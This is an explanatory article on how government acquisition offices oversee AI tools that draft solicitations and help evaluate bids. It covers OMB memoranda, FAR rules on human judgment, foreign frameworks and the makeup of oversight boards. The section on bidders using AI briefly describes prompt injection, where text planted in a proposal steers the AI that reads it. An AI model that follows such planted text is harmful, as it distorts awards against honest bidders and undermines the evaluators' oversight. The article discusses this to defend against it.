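# Cross-functional oversight of AI tools in government acquisition offices

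## AI tools in acquisition offices and the people responsible for decisions

Government acquisition offices plan, award and manage the contracts through which public bodies buy goods and services. Many now use artificial intelligence to research markets, draft solicitations (the documents that invite companies to bid) and help review bids. Cross-functional oversight puts a standing board in charge of supervising these tools. The board is made up of people who buy, people who build or run the software, and people who write the rules or audit compliance with them. It approves tools, monitors them and can stop their use.

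Most of the detailed experience comes from the United States, where the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal purchasing. White House memoranda set general duties for agencies that use AI, but as of late October 2026 no federal acquisition rule governed the use of AI in evaluating bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

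### One contract, step by step

When an agency wants a company to run its cybersecurity, the program manager, who is responsible for getting the agency what it needs, starts by describing the need and finding out what the market offers. This usually involves a request for information (RFI), a public notice asking companies what they could supply. Reading the replies is slow. *Keeping Humans in Command*, a paper by Roe and Turnipseed (2026) with colleagues from the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and elsewhere, gives a hypothetical example in which the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) receives more than 75 replies averaging 50 pages each. A generative AI tool, meaning one that writes text, extracts each company's technical approach and rough costs, groups recurring themes and produces summaries that link back to the original pages. Staff check about a fifth of the extracted data against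 the replies. In the example, the work takes two or three weeks instead of 8–12, but these figures are illustrative, not measured results.

The contracting officer, who has the legal authority to sign, change and end contracts, then turns the need into a solicitation with a statement of work and criteria for judging bids. Commercial tools already exist for this step. *Accelerating the Future* (Novak, Bouffard and Miles, 2025) lists Hazel, which offers an AI "copilot" for writing solicitations, and ACQBOT, which drafts work statements and market research reports. Its descriptions rest partly on information from the companies. Jewell (2026), writing in *AI in Contracting* as head of an innovation branch in the Army's contracting command, suggests that AI should produce 70 to 90 percent of a document and that a professional should question and finish it. A government lawyer reviews the result.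 This review matters because, as Roe and Turnipseed warn, ambiguous AI-drafted language can later give a losing company grounds for a bid protest, a formal challenge to how the government ran the competition or made the award.

When proposals arrive, a panel of evaluators reads them against the criteria and records the strengths, weaknesses and risks of each. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* reports that US Special Operations Command warned bidders in one solicitation that it may use AI at this stage to summarise proposals, check compliance and highlight possible strengths and weaknesses. The command reserved all final judgments to government personnel. *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (Timm, 2026) identifies several tools in agencies' public inventories of AI uses, including one for "co-drafting technical evaluation documents" at the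 Department of Health and Human Services, a civilian agency.

The contracting officer looks at price. Jewell describes a tool that checks a proposal with thousands of lines of materials and gives an "ideal" unit price for each cost element, so the analyst can concentrate on the lines whose prices differ from it. The contracting officer must also determine that the company is "responsible", which roughly means fit and able to perform. The Army's Determination of Responsibility Assistant, known as the DORA bot, automates part of that task through robotic process automation, which is software that carries out an existing routine. The officer still makes the determination.

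The source selection authority makes the final choice. On smaller purchases this is often the contracting officer; on large ones it is usually someone more senior. This official decides whether a technically better proposal justifies a higher price and documents the reasons. If a losing bidder protests, the lawyer has to defend them.

After a contract is awarded, a contracting officer's representative monitors the contractor's work. Jewell expects AI to turn the representative's notes into inspection reports and to draft the government's formal assessment of the contractor. Evaluators in later competitions use these assessments as evidence of past performance, so a misleading sentence in one can distort award decisions long after the contract has ended.

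Nobody has a reliable count of the tools in use. Timm, a lawyer who litigates bid protests, found more than 50 relevant entries in the civilian inventories for 2026, including the Agriculture Department's Procuresight and the Justice Department's Acquisition Support Tool. That count included administrative as well as procurement uses of language-based AI, but the inventories probably still understate the activity. MeriTalk (2026) reported that an official of the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, said in June that the inventories do not capture how agencies are experimenting. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) raises the possibility that evaluators are also using generative AI that the solicitation never disclosed, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

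### Finding text and judging it

George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) sorts these tools by how they work. Rule-based software counts pages or looks for missing attachments, and anyone can inspect its rules. Machine-learning tools classify content by patterns in their training data. Generative tools summarise, draft findings and recommend strengths or weaknesses, and their output cannot be fully traced to predefined rules.

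Whether a tool gives the evaluator a passage from the proposal or a judgment of it matters at least as much for supervision. Roe and Turnipseed use ACQAIRE, a MITRE research programme, as a model. Its tools tag text relevant to an evaluation factor, give the page, and flag contradictions between volumes of a proposal, but they do not produce composite scores or rank bidders.

AI summaries are harder to classify by risk. George Mason University puts them among the lower-risk uses, but its own example suggests some caution. An agency receives twenty proposals of several hundred pages each and uses an AI tool to summarise them by evaluation factor. The evaluators still read the proposals and set the ratings. One bidder then protests that the summary of its proposal omitted important technical features from deep in the text, and the evaluators struggle to explain why the tool gave priority to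 other material. Choosing what to leave out of a summary involves a judgment about what matters. VA leaders showed a related confusion when they likened AI chat tools to a search engine, an analogy that the VA's inspector general called flawed in June 2026, according to Timm.

An office also cannot determine the right level of supervision from the stage of the purchase. In 2025, Novak and colleagues estimated that market research needs "low" oversight and gave the same rating to AI that predicts a vendor's success from past performance, though they said these estimates were provisional. A year later, *Keeping Humans in Command*, which shares five authors with the earlier paper, called for a person to approve past-performance narratives and market research that influences a later source selection. The later position looks sounder, because predicting that a company will perform badly is very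 close to judging its bid.

### Why a person has to decide

US law treats some decisions as inherently governmental functions, which only government officials may perform. For example, an agency may hire a company to support its evaluators, but not to make the award decision. Roe and Turnipseed read one provision, FAR 7.503(c)(12), as requiring direct human involvement in the critical decisions of an acquisition. That is a strong reading of a text that does not mention AI. George Mason University is more careful, and says that whether using AI breaks the rule will depend on who really holds decision authority. If officials adopt AI conclusions without meaningful review, or cannot explain them, critics can argue that the agency has delegated its judgment, even if an official signed the decision. The government is now rewriting the FAR, but the new Part 7 on the official *FAR Overhaul* page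 still covers which functions are inherently governmental.

FAR 15.308 requires the award decision to represent the source selection authority's "independent judgment" and the reasons for any tradeoffs to be documented. The section number may change under the FAR rewrite. A briefing for the Society of American Military Engineers (2026) shows evaluation and award moving to a new Subpart 15.2, though Government Executive (2026) reported in June that the proposed rule for Part 15 was still to come. The rewrite also gives contracting officers and program managers more discretion, which George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) says they will have to exercise "consistently and defensibly".

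The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman makes the fullest legal argument. A court reviewing an award looks for a rational connection between the facts and the choice. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman imagines an understaffed source selection authority who receives a fifty-page AI report with ratings, narratives and a recommended winner, finds no apparent errors and adopts it. In court, the agency can produce a longer record than usual but may be unable to explain why the report's conclusions follow from the solicitation's criteria.

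Source selection authorities have always relied on evaluators whose thinking they did not reconstruct, and courts accept this. Tillipman acknowledges this but sees a practical difference with AI tools, because an official can question a human evaluator, ask for clarification and send a conclusion back for another look. A vendor's licence may prevent officials from examining a commercial tool in the same way, and few acquisition staff have the expertise to do so anyway. Asking the model for its reasoning is a poor substitute because, as PubKGroup notes, studies have found that the "thinking" text a model displays does not necessarily relate to its final output. That text therefore probably cannot replace an official's documented judgment.

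Hallucination and automation bias make a human signature weaker protection than it looks. A hallucination is a fluent AI statement that its source material does not support, such as a draft evaluation that faults a bidder for omitting a staffing plan when the plan is in the proposal. One company is suing over an Army award of roughly $450 million, partly because it says a hallucinated weakness counted against it, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An evaluator who has found ten AI summaries accurate and is close to a deadline may well skim the eleventh. Roe and Turnipseed add a slower danger, which is that junior staff may never learn to recognise an unrealistic assumption for themselves if AI routinely writes the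 first draft.

Under a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve each output before anyone uses it, as when an evaluator accepts, edits or rejects every AI-drafted narrative. Under a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the tool works within set limits while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, a contract specialist might watch for odd results while a tool checks hundreds of proposals against the submission instructions. Roe and Turnipseed's Human Agency Assurance Framework (HAAF), a proposal for governing AI in federal acquisition, allows monitoring alone for repetitive tasks where a single mistake has minor consequences, but requires prior approval for any use in source selection judgments. Prior approval does not eliminate automation bias, and it helps only if the approver has the time and knowledge to reject a bad output.

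### When bidders use AI too

Companies have the same tools and use them to respond to acquisition offices. Anil Chaudhry, a senior adviser at the Department of Transportation, said in October 2026 that a request for information or proposals used to draw "maybe 10" responses and now draws 500, because companies put it into a chatbot and send back the result. Wilkinson (2026), in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, also names several products that draft such responses automatically. Chaudhry gave his numbers in a conference remark, and other figures are much lower. The Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies saw 40% more proposals, nearly 90% of them non-compliant, but it does not identify who ran the survey. It seems clear enough that offices face more text than they used to, but the size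 of the increase is uncertain.

Evaluators can also learn less from a well-written proposal than they once could. *When every proposal is good, what does the government evaluate next?* (2026), a proposal-management firm's commentary published by Federal News Network, calls written proposals a minimum expectation, no longer a competitive advantage. Wilkinson reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked vendors how it should tell hands-on capability from generated text. The Department of Commerce's acquisition lab offers sample language, which it says is not formal policy, requiring bidders to disclose which AI tools they used, for what, and how people checked the output. It also suggests oral presentations, demonstrations and telephone interviews. These look more useful than disclosure, which depends on the bidder's honesty, because live questions test whether the company's people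 understand what they have promised.

The flood also gives agencies a reason to read proposals with AI, which worries Roe and Turnipseed. They call the problem the "AI-to-AI procurement paradox". Bidders' tools learn from past winning proposals and imitate them. If the government's tools also favour resemblance to past winners, incumbents gain and unusual ideas lose, while the process still looks objective. The paper doesn't measure how far proposals have converged, so this mechanism is plausible but not yet demonstrated. It also describes the risk of deliberate manipulation, including prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a document to steer the AI that reads it. These risks depend partly on the tool, because software that points evaluators to passages gives a bidder less to exploit than software that scores proposals.

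### What each profession knows

In the earlier example, an AI summary leaves out a bidder's best feature. An evaluator, developer or auditor working alone could approve the tool and miss the problem. An experienced evaluator can see that the feature matters under the solicitation's criteria. A developer may know that the tool splits long documents into pieces and tends to lose details that span two of them. An auditor will check whether the file contains the summary, the version of the tool that produced it and the evaluator's reasons for relying on it.

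Acquisition staff know the law governing the competition and the details of the particular purchase. Developers, who may work for the government or a vendor, know how the tool fails. A government developer who configured the tool works for the same agency as the acquisition staff and can show them its instructions and test results. A vendor knows more about the underlying model but has a product to sell. Tillipman observes that commercial terms often restrict access to training data, documentation and internal logs. An office may therefore have no right to the information it most needs. An in-house developer can explain what the vendor says but cannot supply the missing information.

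Regulators write the rules and auditors test whether agencies followed them and how well they worked, so both know what an agency will have to prove to outsiders. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed AI purchases and told four agencies, including the VA, to systematically collect lessons from those purchases for others to use. Internal compliance staff do related work, and an office can consult them every day, but they answer to the agency whose conduct is in question.

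The idea of combining these professions is older than the HAAF. *Enhancing Acquisition Outcomes with Artificial Intelligence* (Barlow, Forbes and colleagues, 2024), a MITRE survey for the VA, recommended a cross-functional team of experts for both implementation and oversight. Roe and Turnipseed assert that continuous dialogue among developers, acquisition personnel and regulators has produced the best outcomes in other complex technical fields. They cite no study for this, and a stronger argument for a mixed board is that each group has gaps in what it can see. They also admit that an internal board does not guarantee independence. An auditor who votes to approve a tool, for example, would be poorly placed to audit that approval later. They propose a separate federal auditor for AI in acquisition, possibly within the GAO.

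## What government rules require

A US acquisition office that uses AI mainly has to follow two memoranda issued on 3 April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers the AI that agencies use, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers the AI they buy. An office that wants a tool for summarising bids has to follow M-25-22 during the purchase and M-25-21 once its evaluators start using the tool.

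Both memoranda mix orders with advice, and the difference often depends on whether a sentence uses "must" or "should." They bind only agencies. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a losing bidder would probably struggle to win a case just by showing that the agency skipped one of the memorandum's steps.

The two documents replaced a pair from the Biden administration, M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it. OMB has merged M-24-10's separate labels for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into a single "high-impact" label. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, sees similar elements in the old and new rules on use but describes the new model as more flexible and agency-driven. It had earlier found that agencies and vendors struggle to reconcile AI guidance with the FAR, especially when deciding at what stage of a purchase to assess risk.

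The 2025 memoranda still appear to be in force. On 27 August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, which defers to M-25-21 wherever the two conflict. OMB added a memorandum on "unbiased AI principles" for large language models, M-26-04, in December 2025, but it covers what agencies require from vendors and does not change the oversight structure.

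### The Chief AI Officer and the agency board

Every agency had 60 days, until 2 June 2025, to name a Chief AI Officer. An agency may give the job to its existing chief information officer or chief data officer if that person has significant expertise in AI. The Chief AI Officer keeps the agency's inventory of AI uses, sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, tracks those decisions centrally and establishes a process for independent review before anyone accepts the risk of a high-impact use. The officer must also promote AI adoption, which is in slight tension with overseeing it.

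The large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act also had to convene an AI governance board by 2 July 2025. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs it, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. OMB requires seats for the offices that handle information technology, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Procurement officials, program evaluators and the officials who implement AI in program offices get seats only "when relevant". The board may consult outside experts, and an agency may use an existing committee instead of creating a new one.

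Procurement would surely be relevant if a bid-evaluation tool were on the agenda. Procurement staff are more likely to be absent when the board discusses a general-purpose chatbot that evaluators later use to read proposals. The membership list also has no place for an auditor or inspector general.

M-25-21 doesn't require the board to approve individual tools. Agencies must let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risk of each use, and OMB encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for the work's results. In an acquisition office, that could easily be the head of contracting, who wants faster awards and would also be accepting the tool's risks. The Chief AI Officer has one strong check, the power to reopen any decision about whether a use is high-impact.

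### Whether evaluating bids counts as high-impact

Most of the binding safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, so this classification largely determines how much oversight federal policy requires. OMB's definition of AI also excludes robotic process automation, so the Army's DORA bot probably falls outside M-25-21 altogether.

For everything else, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. OMB names six groups of them:

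- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment "and other programs"
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including sensitive or classified information

The first three groups cover an "entity" as well as an individual, so a company can qualify. An award plainly has a material effect on the companies that competed for it, but it is harder to say which of the six interests it affects. A contract might count as access to "other programs" or to critical government resources, but an agency lawyer could reply that selling to the government differs from receiving housing or credit. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB shortens the test to effects on "rights or safety", which supports the lawyer's argument. The case for coverage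 is stronger for a contract to maintain a hospital's ventilators, which affects health, than for one to supply office furniture.

OMB also lists 15 purposes for which it presumes that AI is high-impact. They include hiring, medical diagnosis and decisions on benefits, but not evaluating bids or awarding contracts. Language translation is on the list when it directly informs an agency decision, so the presumption arguably covers AI that translates a foreign company's proposal but not AI that rates it. An official who wants to overcome the presumption must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, but this requirement does not apply to an acquisition office that considers its evaluation tool low-risk.

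The other half of the test is whether the AI output is "a principal basis" for the decision. OMB allows a high-impact finding "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a human reviewer does not settle the question. OMB also recognises in a footnote that AI can be part of an important decision process without being a principal basis for the decision itself. M-25-22 confusingly paraphrases the test as "the primary basis", which would be harder to meet because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one. The same footnote adopts the meaning in M-25-21, so the broader wording should prevail.

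OPM's hiring guidance contains the most detailed official reading of "principal basis". OPM asks what actually supplied the justification for a decision. It would generally not treat AI output as a principal basis if the tool extracts and summarises an applicant's documents, with references to the originals, and an official reads the underlying record and decides from it. If officials merely ratify the output, or record a reason that restates the AI's reason without checking it, the use is high-impact even though an official signed the decision.

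Selecting a bidder is similar enough to selecting an applicant that the same reasoning applies. A tool that points evaluators to passages would fall outside the definition as long as they read those passages and reach their own findings. If a tool drafts strengths and weaknesses and evaluators sign them almost unchanged, it would meet the "principal basis" half of the test. OPM reasons similarly about AI-drafted qualification requirements that later govern how officials judge applicants, and would treat them as high-impact if nobody independently validates them before use. By analogy, an office should worry about AI-drafted evaluation criteria in a solicitation as well as AI-drafted evaluations.

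This guidance warrants caution. OPM consulted OMB but presents its assessments as its own views, not official OMB determinations, and it is trying to get agencies to use more AI. OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* criticizes agencies for being "overly cautious" in applying the high-impact standard. Even so, the guidance's functional test poses a problem for anyone approving a tool, because whether the tool is high-impact depends on how evaluators behave after approval. The same software could become high-impact during a busy month, when people stop opening the source documents, with no change to its code.

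AI that drafts or rates evaluations can reasonably be considered high-impact when evaluators rely on it heavily, but the text does not require that classification for contract awards in general. An agency that wants certainty would have to settle the question in its own policy.

### What high-impact status triggers

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document seven minimum practices for their high-impact uses of AI. They must safely discontinue any use that does not comply. The right-hand column below applies each practice to a hypothetical tool that drafts findings about proposals.

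| Practice | What OMB requires | What it could mean for the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results and plan for risks. Without access to the model, query it and observe its outputs, or have the vendor run the agency's test data. | Run it on old proposals whose strengths and weaknesses evaluators already know. |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data quality, likely effects, costs and reassessment schedule. Add an independent review and the signature of whoever accepts the risk. | Compare it with evaluation by people alone, and name the official who answers for it. |
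| Monitoring | Test and review the use periodically, where feasible, and look for changes after launch. | Repeat the original test when the vendor updates the model. |
| Training | Train and assess operators on the particular system. | Show evaluators which details it tends to miss. |
| Human oversight | Ensure suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable. | Make sure evaluators can drop the tool mid-competition and carry on. |
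| Remedies | Give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. | Adapt the existing bid protest process. |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate. | Collect complaints from evaluators and bidders. |

The impact assessment comes closest to the check an oversight board would perform. Its independent reviewer must work within the agency and must not have helped develop the AI. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official accepting the risk. OMB gives the reviewer no veto, so that official can apparently accept the risk despite a critical review.

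Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out of interacting with the AI. In acquisition, a pilot on a live competition affects the companies bidding, and if one bidder opts out, evaluators could end up reading some proposals with AI and others without it.

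The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a particular application, but only after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this responsibility, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency then publishes a summary with its justification. These conditions are fairly demanding, so an office that wants to avoid the practices will find it much easier to conclude that its tool is not high-impact.

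Two further deadlines affect tools that are not classed as high-impact. Agencies had until 30 September 2025 to publish a plan for complying with M-25-21, and until 29 December 2025 to develop a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, with safeguards and oversight. That policy may be the most relevant AI rule for an evaluator who uses a chatbot to review proposals.

### A team for each AI purchase

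Cross-functional work is one of M-25-22's three themes. Agencies had to update their acquisition procedures within 270 days so that officials can convene a cross-functional team and include it in decisions about buying AI. OMB suggests including experts in acquisition, information technology, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budgeting, data, law and program evaluation, as well as competition advocates, who push agencies to keep purchases open to more than one supplier.

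Agencies must have a procedure for creating a cross-functional team, but OMB says they "should" follow it for an individual purchase. Once formed, the team helps draw up an initial list of risks and must identify risks to the nine principles for government AI in a 2020 executive order. At this stage, agencies must also identify foreseeable uses of the system and judge, as far as practicable, whether any is likely to be high-impact.

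The cross-functional team in M-25-22 is the nearest thing in the federal rules to the mix of professions that an oversight board needs, but it applies only when an agency buys something. The memorandum covers solicitations issued from 30 September 2025 and options to extend existing contracts after that date. If an acquisition office builds its own tool, or its evaluators start using a chatbot that another part of the agency bought two years earlier, there may be no purchase for the team to review. M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. M-25-21 covers AI functions in use, so it could still apply if evaluators relied on that feature to write their findings, but by then the office would have missed the cross-functional review.

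M-25-22 requires agencies, when practicable, to state in a solicitation whether they plan a high-impact use of the AI system they are buying. This rule does not require them to tell companies that AI will help read their bids, and National Law Review reports that many solicitations do not disclose this.

### The gap in the acquisition rules

Contracting officers already work from the FAR every day, so it would be the natural place for a rule on AI in bid evaluation. It still had no such rule in late October 2026. Industry and legal experts were then urging the FAR Council, the officials who jointly write the regulation, to set standards, Federal News Network reported.

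Lawyers' complaints suggest that useful standards would have to cover disclosure and documentation. A bidder can hardly challenge a use of AI that it never learns about. Burr & Forman also relays Timm's concern that agencies might not document AI-assisted decisions well enough to show the independent judgment that the FAR requires. Evaluators must exercise that judgment whatever software they use, so the lack of specific standards does not allow them to delegate the award. But each office has to decide for itself which tools are acceptable, what to tell bidders and what to keep in the file.

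The FAR Council could act through its rewrite of the FAR. The second round of proposed rules covers Part 15, which governs competitive negotiated purchases, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The General Services Administration has moved faster on a related subject, issuing an AI acquisition policy for new contracts that its staff can use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). That policy was already public when Federal News Network described the gap in bid evaluation.

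### A missing document in the military's software rules

Defense acquisition shows how an office can have plenty of guidance on human oversight without anyone ever having to prove that the oversight exists. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Defense Department's main process for acquiring software. They invented two programs and followed each through the pathway's planning phase. One was an AI system that combines sensor data and recommends targets to a human operator. The other was a conventional flight-planning program, which served as a control. If the rules worked for flight planning but failed for targeting, the weakness probably had to do with AI.

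For each program, they rated the guidance on data, testing, cybersecurity, long-term maintenance and human oversight. Guidance was "explicit" if it gave a direct mandate, role, trigger or content requirement, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing meaningful. For the AI system, they rated the guidance "explicit" on testing and "partial" in the other four areas.

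The department has ethical principles for AI and a long responsible-AI strategy, but human oversight still fell short. Lugo and Davis found that the pathway requires no "Oversight Plan" and has no responsible-AI review gate, a point where the program cannot proceed until someone checks the arrangements. A program manager is subject to the principles, but the core instruction does not require anyone to verify, before development begins, that operators can override the system. For the flight-planning program, ordinary review was generally enough, because a planner can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather data.

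One analyst, the study's only author with direct experience of defense acquisition, assigned all the ratings, so the study doesn't show whether a second expert would agree. It tested written policy against imaginary programs and did not observe a real office. It also concerned AI for military missions, where the stakes and the technology differ from those of a bid-summary tool. The finding that the instruction lacks the plan and gate is more reliable than the rating based on it, because anyone can check the instruction.

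The same weakness could appear in a civilian acquisition office. M-25-21 requires a signed impact assessment, which provides a document and a decision point, but only for high-impact AI. If an office classifies its evaluation tool as not high-impact, the general principles still apply, but the paperwork is no longer mandatory.

### The European Union and Canada

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the supplier and the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 14, suppliers must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. M-25-21 is less specific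 about the overseer, requiring "suitable" human oversight and leaving the rest to agencies.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI would rarely help a company whose bid an AI tool had misread. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses by area, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, but it does not list tender evaluation. Its entry on public benefits covers individuals' eligibility, not companies competing for a contract. Duties for the Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

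Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a federal institution uses a system to make, or help an official make, an administrative decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A contract award plausibly fits that description, although the directive does not list specific areas or single out procurement. The institution completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels based partly on its effects on economic interests, including those of companies.

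Higher levels require more human involvement and stricter peer review and approval. At levels I and II, the system may decide without a person's direct involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points and make the final decision.

This graduated approach avoids the all-or-nothing rule in the US memorandum, where a tool triggers either all seven practices or none. It would not fully suit American source selection, though, because the FAR requires a human official's independent judgment even for an award that would score low on the Canadian scale. A US office could use the Canadian levels to decide how much testing and review a tool needs, and still have a person make the award decision.

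### Room for a board inside the office

None of these rules requires an acquisition office to have its own oversight board. The American agency board may never look at an individual office's tools, and the European and Canadian rules assign duties to institutions and officials without requiring an office-level committee.

US agencies could create a permanent oversight board themselves. OMB encourages them to develop their own risk practices beyond the minimum. An agency could start with the cross-functional team in M-25-22, make it permanent, and extend its remit from new purchases to every AI tool the acquisition office uses. The board's authority would have to come from the agency's internal policy. Under both memoranda, officials keep the powers that other laws and policies give them, so the board could withdraw a tool from a competition but could not take the award decision away from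 the source selection authority.

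## Who sits on an oversight board and what it may decide

In the HAAF paper of April 2026, Roe and Turnipseed propose an oversight board for an acquisition office, with members from acquisition, program management, law, privacy, cybersecurity, data governance, and independent testing and audit. Their one-paragraph description names the board's functions and duties but includes no rules on its chair, quorum, deadlines or disagreements. An office that wanted such a board would have to write most of the rules itself.

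### What the HAAF board would do

The board would keep an inventory of how the office uses AI in acquisition. The inventory would list each use rather than each product, because one team may use a chatbot to tidy emails while another uses the same chatbot to summarise bids. The board would also assign each use an oversight tier, which sets how much human control it needs, and decide who may approve uses at each level of risk. It could then leave minor approvals to other people.

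The board would also approve validation plans, which set out how staff will test a tool before relying on it, and the measures for monitoring the tool afterwards. For a tool that summarises proposals, the plan might specify how many old proposals to test and which omissions count as failures. If developers chose these measures by themselves, they could easily pick ones on which their tool does well.

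Once a tool is in use, the board would review incidents, signs of drift (a change in performance as the model or the documents it reads change) and "material user overrides", where staff reject or substantially alter the output. Override counts are hard to interpret. A tool is probably poor if evaluators reject a third of its draft findings, but if they reject none, the tool may be excellent or the evaluators may have stopped checking. To find out which, the board would need to compare a sample of accepted drafts with the proposals.

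Roe and Turnipseed also want the board to consult industry, keep up with what current AI tools can do, and publish a short quarterly bulletin on approved uses, controls and lessons learned. The bulletin could include the lessons from AI purchases that GAO, in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), told four agencies to collect. Roe and Turnipseed don't say whether bidders could read it. If the bulletin were public, companies could learn what kinds of AI may be used to read their proposals, but the office would have to leave out anything that helped them write for the tool instead of the evaluators.

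The list of duties does not include stopping a tool. Elsewhere, Roe and Turnipseed recommend a "circuit breaker" that would automatically suspend AI-assisted evaluation when a predefined trigger occurs, such as a drop in the tool's confidence score or a protest that cites AI-generated content. They don't name an official who could suspend a tool for a reason nobody had predicted. The protest trigger also looks too easy to set off, because a company could halt the tool with an unproven allegation.

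### Developers and regulators without a vote

Roe and Turnipseed emphasize dialogue with developers and regulators, but their board has no reserved seat for either group. Vendors are included only as part of the "industry" that the board consults, and outside regulators are not included at all. The function called "independent testing and audit" might include government engineers or auditors, but Roe and Turnipseed don't specify who would perform it or what those people must be independent of.

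Leaving these groups off the board is mostly sensible, because people can take part in a dialogue without voting. Each group could vote, advise the board, or review its work from outside. The right role depends on what the group's members stand to gain, whether they may see confidential bids, and whether they will later have to audit or judge the board's decision. The Procurement Integrity Act bars officials from disclosing proposals, or the government's evaluation of them, to unauthorised people before an award.

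**Acquisition staff** should vote, because they know what an error would do to a competition. But they have an interest in approving a tool that would clear their backlog, so a contracting officer who wants a tool for a live competition should present the request and let colleagues vote on it. The source selection authority for that competition should not vote either, because an official who has voted for a tool may find it harder to distrust its output later. Acquisition staff from another office could serve as outside reviewers, but they would need authorisation before reading any bids.

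**Government developers** make good advisers on tools they have built because they can show the board test results and known failures. If they vote, however, they are judging their own work. An engineer who did not help build the tool could vote or run the independent tests. Neither role normally requires access to live bids, since the office can test on old proposals with confidential details removed.

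**Vendors** have a direct financial interest in approval, so they can't credibly act as outside reviewers of their own products. Some AI companies also compete for government contracts or work with companies that do. NASA (2025) lets the chair of its agency-wide AI board invite industry representatives to present information, but they cannot take part in decisions or closed executive sessions. An acquisition office could use the same rule. The vendor would answer questions about the model and leave before the board discusses a competition.

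Roe and Turnipseed suggest that federally funded research and development centres, such as those MITRE runs, could provide neutral places to test tools. These centres probably have fewer conflicts of interest than vendors, but five of the paper's eight authors work for MITRE, which could receive the testing work. An office should consider this possible conflict when choosing a tester.

**Outside rule-makers**, such as OMB or the FAR Council, are better as advisers than as board members. They could not realistically sit on every office's board, and an office might treat one official's vote as a ruling that its tool is lawful. Written answers that apply to every agency would be fairer and more useful. Rule-makers can also review boards from outside and change a rule that boards keep misunderstanding, without seeing any bids.

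**Auditors** should not vote. The professional standards in GAO's *Independence* list serving as a voting member of an entity's management committee as an example of a threat to an auditor's independence. Other examples are approving a program's policy and reporting on how well a system works after helping to design it. If a law requires an auditor to sit on such a committee and no safeguard is adequate, the auditor has to disclose the threat when claiming to have followed the standards.

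The standards allow some kinds of advice, so an auditor could explain what evidence auditors would look for in a future audit, but should not design the controls or declare the tool ready. An agency's own compliance staff could take the seat that Roe and Turnipseed call "audit", as long as nobody later presents their work as an independent audit. Anyone who might decide a bid protest about the tool should not vote or give the board private advice.

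### An auditor outside the agency

The HAAF calls for independent audits, but Roe and Turnipseed acknowledge that no institution has the authority or resources to carry them out under the framework. They propose a separate federal auditor, perhaps in GAO, with standing authority to audit these tools, search protest records for patterns involving AI, and publish its findings. They compare the idea to the inspector general system, in which officials audit and investigate agencies from within.

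Congress created that system for a similar reason. In 1978, a Senate committee wrote that there was an "inherent conflict of interest" when auditors answered to someone whose programs they were auditing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency, whereas an oversight board reports only inside the agency. Its members may be reluctant to announce that a tool they approved has distorted an award.

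A central auditor could also notice problems that no single board would. If six agencies use the same model and it tends to miss material in appendices, each board might see one odd complaint, while an auditor with access to all six could see the pattern. GAO would be well suited to this work because it already reviews AI purchases and belongs to Congress. GAO recognises in its auditing standards that auditors in one branch of government have some structural protection when they audit another.

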